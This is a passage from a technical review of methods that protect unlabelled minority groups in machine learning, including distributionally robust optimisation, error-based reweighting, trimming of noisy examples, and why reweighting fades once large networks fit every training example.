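The two aims can overlap, since a minority may respond differently from the overall population. In an artificial test with a majority and a minority, Xue and Sun found that stronger robustness narrowed the gap between the groups' risks but raised the overall risk. They chose the strength using a small set of examples with group labels, aiming to keep the minority's risk no more than 25% above the majority's. A developer with no group labels could not check this.

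In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) also study repeated retraining, but their set of distributions allows small changes to the examples themselves as well as changes in weight, mainly to account for limited or noisy data. They prove convergence under assumptions that include a strongly convex loss, and they test the method in a simulation of credit scoring. Their result strengthens the case that robust retraining can converge, but it does not show that a minority group will still be present when it does.

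Retraining can also go wrong when people stay but their outcomes are missing. A lender, for example, does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the usual convergence guarantees. They instead train for the worst case within a confidence interval for the missing outcomes. In their lending experiments, this gave results close to those of retraining with every outcome known. A similar approach for departed users would need outside information about how well the new model would serve them.

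### The missing live test

A limited search of research papers found no live test since 2025 that compared average-loss and robust retraining over several rounds and tracked whether a minority group stayed. Shashidhar and colleagues report that, in simulations, balancing accuracy between listeners with popular and niche tastes reduced the bias towards popular music.

*CORAL* (2026) comes closer to a live test. It describes an AI agent that adjusted a video recommender over several rounds, using the measured results of each change. Settings for highly active users tend to work badly for new users with little viewing history. The agent later chose separate settings for different kinds of users, including these new users, whose viewing sessions rose by 0.23%. The developers knew the segments in advance, did not use DRO, and measured viewing sessions rather than each segment's share of users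 over time. The result shows that a company can run repeated live experiments and examine badly served users separately, but it provides little evidence about unlabelled groups.

A direct test would randomly assign users to two versions of a service, one trained on average loss and one trained robustly, and retrain each only on its own users' data. If the versions shared data, people who stayed because of robust training would keep supplying examples to the average-loss version, which could hide the feedback loop. The developer would also need a labelled panel or survey to estimate each group's share of users. The test could take years, since average loss failed after 300 rounds in the simulated classifier, which would be almost six years even with weekly retraining.

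## Reweighting examples by a model's own mistakes

DRO guards against high loss in any sufficiently large set of examples, even if the examples have nothing else in common. Several other methods use a model's errors to guess which examples come from a neglected group, then give those examples more weight. Some of these methods have performed better on small groups than DRO in benchmark tests. However, each relies on an assumption about how errors relate to groups, and most of the published results also relied on some group labels.

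### A second model that selects regions of high loss

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models against each other. The *learner* does the actual task, such as predicting whether someone has a high income. The *adversary* receives each example's features and correct label and gives it a score f between 0 and 1. With n examples, the weight of example i is

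wᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ).

The models take turns training. The adversary changes its scores to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the learner then changes its parameters to lower it. The 1 in the formula keeps every example in training, and dividing by the total score stops the adversary from raising all the weights at once.

If the adversary gives one region of the data a score of 1 and everything else 0, the learner minimises the average loss over all the data plus the average loss in that region. If the region contains 5% of the examples, each of them has a weight of 21, compared with 1 for each example elsewhere, and together they have 52.5% of the total weight.

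The adversary can only select groups that it can identify from the features and labels, which Lahoti and colleagues call *computationally identifiable* groups. They mostly used a linear adversary, which worked best on their small datasets. A linear adversary can select people with low values of some feature, for example, but not scattered individuals who happen to have high losses.

This restriction can help where DRO fails. In an earlier example, a quarter of the majority had a loss of 1, the rest of the majority had 0 and the whole minority had 0.5, so CVaR at 20% gave the minority no weight. If the majority's bad recordings are scattered at random, any region of majority recordings that the adversary can select has a mean loss of about 0.25, so the adversary would select the minority, whose mean loss is 0.5. But a group that can't be identified from the features and labels gets no protection,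 however large it is. A more flexible adversary can select finer groups, but it can also select individual outliers.

The tests used three datasets, covering income (Adult), law school admissions (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). The researchers removed race and sex from the data, chose all settings by overall performance, and used the removed attributes only to measure the results. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. These are the AUCs for the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs:

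| Dataset | Average loss | DRO, tuned the same way | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains over average-loss training are small, and the method did slightly worse on COMPAS. But the experiments used no group labels for training or tuning, which is rare in this literature.

Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels and that its groups are harder to identify. A linear model guessed race correctly for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in LSAC, but only 61% in COMPAS. These accuracies are weak support, because always guessing the largest group would also score well in a dataset where most people are of one race.

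### Training twice

*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), is simpler:

1. Train a model on average loss for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the *error set*.
3. Train a new model, counting each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

The developer then discards the first model. The method assumes that a briefly trained model learns a simple pattern that works for most of the data, so its errors are concentrated in groups where the pattern fails.

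Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training examples come from a minority, and that the first model misclassifies 300 of these and 475 of the rest. With λ = 20, the weights are:

| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 500 | 9,500 |
| Misclassified | 300 | 475 |
| Weight of misclassified examples | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Weight of other examples | 200 | 9,025 |
| Total weight | 6,200 | 18,525 |

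The minority's share of the weight rises from 5% to about 25%, even though most of the error set comes from the majority. A larger λ raises it further, to 35% at λ = 100, but never above 39%, the minority's share of the error set.

A group's average weight is 1 + (λ − 1) × its error rate, which is 12.4 for the minority and 1.95 for everyone else. If the first model had the same error rate in both groups, the minority's share would stay at 5% for any λ.

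Within the minority group, only the misclassified examples get extra weight. The 200 minority examples that the first model classified correctly made up 2% of the original data but have only 0.8% of the new weight. If they differ from the other 300, for instance because their speakers have milder accents, the second model may fit them less well than the first did.

A developer would have to adapt the method for a speech recogniser, because recognisers often get at least one word wrong in a long recording. The developer could count a recording as an error only if its word error rate exceeds some threshold, but would then have another setting to choose.

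### When to stop the first model

The result depends heavily on when the first model stops training. Suppose that its errors developed as follows, with the third row repeating the example above:

| First model stops | Minority errors | Other errors | Minority's share of error set | Minority's share of weight (λ = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost immediately | 250 | 4,750 | 5% | 5% |
| Early | 400 | 1,900 | 17% | 15% |
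| As in the example | 300 | 475 | 39% | 25% |
| Late | 150 | 95 | 61% | 23% |
| Very late | 20 | 10 | 67% | 8% |
| After fitting every example | 0 | 0 | – | 5% |

A first model trained too briefly does little better than guessing, and its errors are unrelated to group membership, while one trained for too long leaves few misclassified examples to upweight.

The best λ also depends on the stopping time. In the "late" row, raising λ to 100 would give the minority 45% of the weight, more than the earlier error set could provide at any λ. But nearly all of that weight would go to 150 examples, which a large network could memorise.

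Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their image tasks when they varied the first model's stopping time between 20 and 100 epochs. Accuracy on the worst-served group was high when that model stopped after 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it stopped earlier or later. In another task, with a much larger dataset, they chose to stop after one epoch. A developer without group labels would see only the total number of errors, which falls from 5,000 to 775 to zero in the table, and could not tell from that total which row was best.

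### Training one model to be biased

*Learning from Failure*, by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased towards whatever it learns most easily. Its loss multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the network currently assigns to the correct label and q is a setting. With q = 0.5, the multiplier is three times as large for an example with p = 0.9 as for one with p = 0.1, so the network keeps reinforcing the patterns it picked up first.

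The second network is the one that the developer deploys. It trains on the same examples, each with the weight

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss).

If an example has a loss of 2.0 under the biased network and 0.5 under the second, its weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, its weight is 0.2.

The method needed the deliberate bias in a test on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. It was 74.0% accurate on test images where colour did not predict the digit. Training the first network with an ordinary loss instead reduced accuracy to 49.9%, about the same as standard training.

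Nam and colleagues assume that the model fails a group because it relies on a misleading pattern that is easier to learn than the real task. When they reversed the digit test, so that the model had to identify the colour and the digit was the misleading clue, standard training was almost perfect. But a speech recogniser may handle an accent badly simply because its training data contain too few recordings of it. The method might still give those recordings more weight, but the argument for it doesn't cover this case.

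### Inferring groups, then protecting them

Another approach is to guess the missing group labels and then use them as if they were real. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) do this with a method called GEORGE in *No Subclass Left Behind*:

1. Train a model on average loss.
2. Take the activations of its second-to-last layer as a description of each example, and sort the examples of each class into clusters. The procedure chooses the number of clusters automatically, based on how well separated they are.
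3. Train a new model with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups.
4. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster in the validation data.

The method assumes that groups with low accuracy have different activations in the first model from other groups in the same class. If two groups in a class had identical activations, the model would make the same predictions for both and be equally accurate on them. A large accuracy gap therefore implies some difference in activations, though the clusters may still mix the groups. Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which are frequently the ones with low accuracy, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data into more clusters than necessary and then filtered out the spurious ones.

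Across four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst group by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with true group labels. If the worst group started with an error rate of 40%, these reductions would bring it to about 31% and 20%. GEORGE used no group labels for training or choosing a model.

*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), by Creager and others, uses errors instead of clusters to group the data. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method infers group labels from a standard model's mistakes, then trains a second model to be invariant to those labels. This is meant to make the relationship between features and answers hold in every inferred group, so the method is useful only if the errors divide the data into groups that matter.

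Developers who can label a small sample can also use the method in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026). It trains a model to guess group membership and adjusts that model so that robust training on its guesses gives a low worst-group loss on labelled validation data. The guesses need not be accurate, as long as they lead to a model that works well for each group. The method also learns the strength of the robustness during training, so developers don't have to train a separate model for each candidate value. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) also learns example weights from validation data, using only three parameters, but it is mainly meant to handle mislabelled examples.

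### The original results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Most comparisons of these methods use two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, birds are pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the images. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to decide whether someone has blond hair. Blond men make up only 0.9% of its training images.

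Liu and colleagues compared five methods using the same type of pretrained network. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
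| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Group DRO used a group label for every training example. The other four methods used no group labels in training, but the researchers chose their settings using validation images with group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all had lower worst-group accuracy than the figures shown for training on average loss.

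On Waterbirds, the error set in Just Train Twice contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19% of the set. The chosen λ of 100 implies that the group's share of the weight rose from 1.2% to roughly 16%. For blond men in CelebA, with λ = 50, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.9% to about 8%.

The choice of individual examples within each group made little difference. When the researchers replaced each bird picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The first model seems to help mainly by roughly identifying groups.

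CVaR DRO also upweights difficult examples, but it reselects them at every training step. On Waterbirds, the selected examples sometimes included as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land. To test whether reselection explained the difference between the methods, Liu and colleagues updated the error set of Just Train Twice during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. With updates every 50 epochs it was 88.6%, higher than with no updates, so frequent updates seem to cause the harm.

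A model's errors can track something other than the intended group. On CivilComments, where the task is to flag toxic online comments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, but its error set mostly picked out toxic comments, the rarer class. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were at least ten times rarer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

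### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have higher reported worst-group accuracies, but the leading ones also use more group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Its method penalises a classifier for relying on feature differences between groups that share the same correct answer. It needs a group label for every training example to compute these differences, so it is unsuitable for unlabelled groups.

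Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments in *ProME*. Their method measures how much closer each training example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the examples at the median and trains the network, without group labels, to perform similarly on both halves. The developer then refits the final layer of several saved versions on validation data with group labels, giving each group equal weight, and keeps the best version.

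Much of the final accuracy seems to come from refitting the final layer. In one matched comparison, two ways of splitting the data gave worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 78.9% before refitting, and 90.6% and 90.3% after it. How the method inferred groups hardly mattered once the developer had labels for refitting. Just Train Twice used validation labels only to choose settings, so its lower scores don't show that its way of finding groups is worse.

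Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, while Park and colleagues report 78.6%. For average-loss training on CelebA, they report 47.2% and 62.6%, respectively. These differences are as large as many of the differences between methods, and both recent papers took many of their comparison figures from earlier work.

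For a developer with no group labels at all, the older results for adversarial reweighting and GEORGE are more relevant than these higher scores. Wang and colleagues list one newer method, XRM, that also infers groups without group labels in the training or validation data.

### Comparison with DRO

| Method | Groups it protects | What the developer must choose | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR or chi-square DRO | Any group above a minimum size | The minimum size | The robust risk is at least as high as the group's risk |
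| Adversarial reweighting | Groups that the adversary can pick out from features and labels | The type of adversary | Limits the group's training loss, but only if the adversary finds the worst region |
| Just Train Twice | Groups with more errors early in training | Stopping time and λ | None |
| Learning from Failure | Groups for which an easily learned pattern fails | The strength of the bias, q | None |
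| GEORGE | Groups that form separate clusters | Little, since clustering is automatic | Only under strong assumptions about the data and clusters |

Just Train Twice has no guarantee for the minority, as the case with 10,000 examples shows. If the second model's weighted average loss on the training data is J, the minority's loss could be as high as about 49 × J, compared with 20 × J for a model whose ordinary average loss is J. The reweighting may protect the minority better in practice, but a low value of its objective gives less assurance that the minority's loss is low.

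ProME has a bound on the risk of the true groups, but the bound relies on each group's data closely resembling one of the two halves. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so they can be at most 2.4% of either half. The mismatch alone then adds at least 0.976 to the bound on the group's error rate, making the bound useless for a group this small.

DRO has the strongest guarantee, but in Liu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, CVaR DRO had lower worst-group accuracy than both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice. The CVaR bound holds however a model was trained, so a developer can train with Just Train Twice and then compute CVaR on held-out data to get an upper limit on the risk of every group above the chosen size.

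### Using these methods when users can leave

None of these experiments involved users who could leave, so their relevance to repeated retraining can only be inferred. Just Train Twice would only partly offset a group's decline. Suppose the minority in the example shrinks from 500 to 250 of the 10,000 examples. With the same error rates and λ, its share of the weight falls from 25% to 14%. The first model would probably have a higher error rate on a smaller group, and if that rate rose from 60% to 80%, the share would be 18%. The developer could raise λ to make up the difference, but would first have to notice that the group had shrunk.

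The developer must also decide which model supplies the errors in each round. Reusing the deployed model's mistakes would take less computation than training a new first model, but it could undo the protection. If the deployed model has a 10% error rate for both groups, upweighting its errors leaves the minority with 5% of the weight. The next model is then likely to neglect the minority again, and some minority members may leave before another round restores the group's weight. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues updated the error set frequently, which suggests that this risk is real, although their test took place within a single training run. Training a new first model on average loss each time avoids the problem.

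Adversarial reweighting depends less on a group's size, because the adversary upweights regions with a high mean loss and can give even a small one about half of the weight. But with only a few dozen examples left, a region may have the highest mean loss only by chance. Small clusters are also the hardest for GEORGE to find. Neither DRO nor any of these methods can give weight to a group that has disappeared from the data.

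A developer with a small labelled sample from one group can test for these problems before release. They can repeat the earlier experiment, removing some of the group's training examples, but this time rerun the whole reweighting procedure with the same settings. Comparing the result with the one for average loss would show whether reweighting makes the group less vulnerable to losing members.

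## When the hardest examples are noise, and when the network fits everything

Robust training and error upweighting both use a model's losses to find the people it serves badly. This works only if enough of the high losses come from a neglected group, and if the training losses stay above zero long enough to influence the model. Mislabelled data undermine the first condition, and large neural networks undermine the second.

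### Flipped labels take weight from the minority

In the error-upweighting example, the first model misclassifies 300 of the 500 minority examples and 475 of the other 9,500, and the second model counts each mistake 20 times. Now suppose that annotators gave the wrong label to another 475 majority examples. If the first model predicts their true labels, it disagrees with the annotators, so errors outside the minority rise to 950:

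| | Clean labels | With 475 flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's weight | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| Everyone else's weight | 18,525 | 27,550 |
| Minority's share of the weight | 25% | 18% |
| Minority's share of the error set | 39% | 24% |

The flipped examples are less than 5% of the data but carry 28% of the weight, more than the whole minority does. A larger multiplier cannot restore the original 25%, because the minority's share of the weight cannot exceed its share of the error set.

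CVaR has the same problem. If a share ε of the data is noise with very high losses, the noise gets ε/a of the weight, where a is the CVaR fraction. Noise in 5% of the data would get a quarter of the weight at a = 20% and all of it at a = 5%. A developer who lowers a to protect smaller groups therefore needs cleaner data.

A better model can make this worse. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If the model assigns the true label a probability of 90%, an example with a flipped label has a loss of 2.3, and at 99% the loss is 4.6. A minority example whose recorded label is assigned a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69. Chi-square DRO is especially vulnerable, since its weights grow with the loss.

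### What noise does to robust training

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, with a small neural network and 5,049 training examples. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served of four groups defined by race or sex. Their accuracy also jumped up and down between epochs, even though their robust losses fell steadily on both training and test data.

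The researchers then trained a model on average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained it, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the results of average-loss training barely changed, but the DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

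The flipping test is good evidence that label noise harms DRO. The cleaning test is weaker evidence, because it removed a fifth of the data simply for being hard to predict. Some of those examples may have been accurate records of people whose behaviour the model could not predict.

A developer can look for the same instability without group labels. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy between epochs was 0.7 percentage points for average-loss training, 8.9 for chi-square DRO and 11.5 for CVaR. A high learning rate can also cause large jumps, so the developer should inspect the examples with the most weight before attributing the jumps to wrong labels.

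### Discarding the worst examples first

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, assumes that the training distribution is a mixture,

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃,

where P is the clean distribution and P̃ can be anything. The *DORO risk* is the lowest robust risk among all distributions that could be the clean part. In effect, the method sets aside the fraction ε of examples with the highest loss and takes the worst case over the rest. Training follows the batch procedure described earlier, except that it first ignores the εn highest losses in each batch of n examples, rounded down.

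An example that the method ignores in one step may count in a later one, so no data are lost permanently. The number of ignored examples is rounded down, so if ε is 0.5%, the method ignores none in a batch of 100, and the developer needs batches of at least 200 for it to ignore any.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group risk on clean data is at most the larger of

3 × (CVaR after trimming) and (3σ/a) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

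where a is the smallest group's share and σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss on clean data. The developer's ε must be at least the true noise level. The guarantee is looser than CVaR's on clean data, which has no factor of 3 and no second term.

They also bound how much the resulting model's robust risk on clean data can exceed the best model's. If the fourth power of the loss has a bounded mean, this excess grows at most in proportion to ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for chi-square DRO. Reducing noise from 1% to 0.1% would therefore cut the first bound by a factor of 5.6 but the second by only 1.8. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the contaminated data can improve on these rates. A better trimming rule thus could not remove chi-square DRO's greater sensitivity to noise, which comes from the objective.

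In experiments, trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DRO with trimming | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Some of the gains are small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence intervals for chi-square DRO on CelebA overlap heavily, and trimming beats average-loss training on COMPAS by less than half a point. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose the settings and the best epoch, and the trimmed methods had an extra setting to tune. The table therefore gives a favourable estimate of what a developer without labels could achieve.

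### How trimming can remove the minority

Suppose that 20% of the clean data comes from a minority with a loss of 0.9, and everyone else has a loss of 0.1. Another source of errors corrupts 2% of the training data, giving those examples a loss of 5. CVaR at 20% then depends on how much the developer discards:

| Share of data discarded | Share of minority discarded | CVaR of the rest | Minority's share of the weight |
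|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.31 | 90% |
| 2% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.80 | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 64% |
| 20% | 92% | 0.18 | 10% |

Discarding exactly 2% makes the objective equal to the minority's true risk. Discarding more lowers the objective even though the model has not changed, because the calculation leaves out more of the minority. The DORO guarantee still holds, but only because its second term grows. With 20% discarded, the guarantee's upper bound on the minority's risk is about 3.1, while the actual risk is 0.9.

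This example favours trimming because the noise has a higher loss than the minority. A transcript with one wrong word may have a lower loss than a correct transcript of an unfamiliar dialect, and in that case trimming would remove the correct transcript first.

On CelebA, the smallest of the 16 groups makes up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could remove it entirely. With a = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked when the researchers discarded 0.5% and fell when they discarded more. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The peak could equally be where trimming began to remove members of small groups, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. The best value of a for the trimmed methods was 0.25, about thirty times the smallest group's share, so the guarantee did not cover that group.

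### Protection against deliberate contamination

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, consider harsher noise, in which an adversary inspects the clean sample and replaces a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points. They separate this corruption, which happens before training, from the change in distribution that the model may face after deployment. Their problem reduces to ordinary outlier-robust learning if the distribution does not change, and to standard DRO if the data are clean. They point out that many earlier formulations lack one or both of these properties.

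Their method allows distributions within a fixed Wasserstein-1 distance, which is how far the data would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For the models they study, this form of DRO is equivalent to minimising average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's parameters. This requires averages of the input features, which the algorithm replaces with robust estimates that outliers cannot shift far.

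With enough data, the result is within a constant times √ε of the best achievable robust risk. The proof requires a linear model, a convex loss that changes at a limited rate with the model's score, and clean features with bounded covariance. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee that an efficient algorithm can achieve for the combined problem. They also warn that sets like CVaR's may amplify outliers.

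The method protects an unlabelled minority less than this might suggest. The Wasserstein distance from the whole population to a group with share α is (1 − α) times the distance from the group to everyone else. Protecting a small, distinctive group therefore requires a large radius, and the developer cannot work out how large from the group's size alone.

The theorem also does not rule out a solution that ignores a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the data can lie ten standard deviations from everyone else without violating the limit on covariance. Removing it would shift the overall mean by 0.1 standard deviations, which is √0.01, and the theorem allows errors of this order.

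### What can separate a group from noise

Suppose 3% of the voice commands in a dataset have labels that contradict the rest of the data. The speakers might come from a region where the commands mean something else, or the annotators might have been careless. The model should learn these examples in the first case and ignore them in the second, but the recordings and labels could be identical in both, so any training method would return the same model.

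Losses contain even less information than the full dataset. A list in which 3% of examples have a loss of 2 looks the same whether those examples come from one accent or are scattered at random. Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present DORO as one that can. It works if outliers have higher losses than the minority and the developer has a reasonable estimate of how many outliers there are.

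Adversarial reweighting and clustering assume that members of a group share recognisable features and that noisy examples do not. This helps with random mistakes but not with systematic ones. If a transcription contractor consistently mishears one accent, the noisy examples are the group's own recordings. Only correct transcripts would solve the problem, because upweighting those recordings teaches the model the wrong words and discarding them removes the speakers from the training data.

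Repeated recordings from the same person can also help, because an accent persists across recordings but random labelling mistakes usually do not. Suppose the 10,000 examples come from 500 users with 20 recordings each, and 25 of the users belong to the minority. Including the flipped labels, the first model disagrees with the recorded label on 60% of minority recordings and 10% of the others. If errors are independent within each user, nearly all 25 minority users have at least six errors, as do about five of the other 475. The minority then makes up about 82% of the users with at least six errors, but accounts for only 24% of the individual errors.

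The developer can also have people relabel the error set. In the example, the set contains 1,250 examples, so relabelling it costs an eighth as much as relabelling all the data and would find every flipped label. The annotators need to understand the minority's speech, or their corrections may add new errors for the same group.

### When every training loss reaches zero

A large network can eventually fit both the flipped labels and the correct ones. The error set is then empty, CVaR on the training data is zero, and the weights have no effect because no example has any loss. In many cases, the weights applied earlier in training have not led the network to a fairer solution either.

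Zhai and colleagues define *generalised reweighting* as any method that gives each training example a weight at each step and updates the model to lower the weighted average loss. The weights may be fixed, as they are for the second model in Just Train Twice, or change during training, as in CVaR, chi-square DRO and group DRO. Average-loss training is the special case of equal weights.

Their first theorem concerns linear models with more parameters than training examples, squared loss and linearly independent inputs. If a reweighting method drives the training error to zero, the final model depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights. Each gradient step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one point reachable this way from the starting point fits all the labels, so every method that fits them ends there, though the weights can change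 the path it takes.

In a small version of the mean-estimation example, nine people have the value +1 and one has −1. The model predicts each person's value by adding a shared parameter to a parameter specific to that person. All parameters start at zero, so the prediction for a new person is the shared parameter.

Without the personal parameters, average-loss training would set the shared parameter to 0.8, and giving the two groups equal total weight would set it to 0. With them, each step changes the shared parameter by the sum of the changes to the personal ones. When the model fits everyone, each personal parameter equals that person's value minus the shared parameter s. Adding these up gives s = 8 − 10s, so s = 8/11, or about 0.73, whatever the weights were. The squared loss is then 0.07 for a new member of the larger group and 2.98 for a new member of the smaller group.

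Copying the minority person's example several times would not help, because this has the same effect as giving it a larger weight. Data from eight more minority members would bring the shared parameter to 0.

### How far the result extends

A second theorem guarantees that the training error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value. This theorem does not cover CVaR directly, because CVaR sets many weights to zero at any given step. The first theorem still applies if training brings CVaR to zero, since every example's loss must then be zero too. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

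Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted neural network and one trained on average loss become arbitrarily close as the networks get wider, if both start from the same parameters and train indefinitely. The theorem assumes squared loss, a small learning rate, fully connected layers, a smooth activation function and a particular way of setting the initial parameters. These conditions make the network behave almost like a linear model throughout training. Many practical networks violate several of these conditions, so the theorem is a strong reason for caution about reweighting but does not prove that it fails in every large network.

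Their paper also extends the conclusion to classification. It cites experiments in which the effect of fixed weights faded over training and DRO methods fell to the level of average-loss training after enough epochs. Zhai, the lead author, later concluded in *Contextures* that reweighting heuristics usually do not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

A developer can check for this failure by comparing CVaR on the training data and on held-out data. If it is near zero on the training data but high on the held-out data, the network has fitted its training examples but performs poorly for similar new people. The developer can also train two models from the same starting point, one with reweighting and one on average loss. If their held-out predictions differ no more than those of two average-loss models with different random seeds, the weights are having little effect.

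### Why regularisation has to be strong

A penalty on the size of the parameters prevents the model from fitting every example exactly, so the weights can matter again. In the example with ten people, suppose that the developer minimises the weighted average squared loss plus a penalty times the sum of the squared parameters:

| Penalty | Prediction for new people, average loss | Prediction for new people, balanced weights | Prediction for the minority training example, balanced weights |
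|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.28 |

With a penalty of 0.01, the model still fits the training data closely and the weights barely matter. With a penalty of 1, balanced weights bring the prediction for new people close to the fair value of 0, but the model fits the training data badly. This matches the general result of Zhai and colleagues that regularisation changes the outcome only if it noticeably reduces training performance.

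Early stopping has a similar effect. Under balanced weights, the two groups at first pull equally hard on the shared parameter, so it stays near 0. As the minority person's own parameter reduces most of that person's error, the pull towards −1 weakens and the shared parameter drifts up towards 0.73. Stopping before this drift keeps the benefit of the weights. Zhai and colleagues kept the best epoch for each method when they tested DORO, so the gains from robust training in those experiments do not contradict the theorem.

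### Why average-loss training may need longer

Early stopping can harm the minority when the developer trains on average loss. In the image experiments described earlier from *When majority rules, minority loses*, the minority's accuracy caught up late. The paper's theory splits the total loss into a majority part L₁ and a much smaller minority part L₀. τ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of L₀, and δ is the smallest absolute curvature of L₁ in any direction, near the points where its gradient is zero.

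If τ is small enough, each solution for the total loss lies within 4τ/δ of a solution for the majority alone, which the paper calls a *stereotypical* predictor. Except within 2τ/δ of a stereotypical predictor, every small gradient step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training therefore favours the majority for most of the distance it covers. The last part, where the minority gains, is short but slow because the gradients there are tiny.

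In one test with a 3% minority, the majority-only and full solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters, but moving from the first to the second took 469 epochs. In a similar test from a random start, training accuracy passed 99% after 100 epochs overall and after 140 for the minority. On the Adult dataset, where the minority was high-income women, reaching 90% accuracy took 416% more training for the minority than for everyone.

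Longer training helps only if the model can fit both groups. The paper's simplest example has one parameter x, a majority loss of x²/2 and a minority loss of 0.01 × (x − c)²/2. Minimising the majority loss alone gives x = 0, and minimising the sum of the two losses gives x ≈ 0.0099c. With a learning rate of 0.01, moving x 99% of the way from the first solution to the second takes roughly 450 steps and reduces the minority's loss by only 2%.

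How long to train therefore depends on the objective. If the model has enough capacity and is trained on average loss, it makes sense to continue after the average loss levels off. Reweighting makes the minority count heavily from the start, and training until every loss disappears can lose that advantage.

### Larger models and the gap on new data

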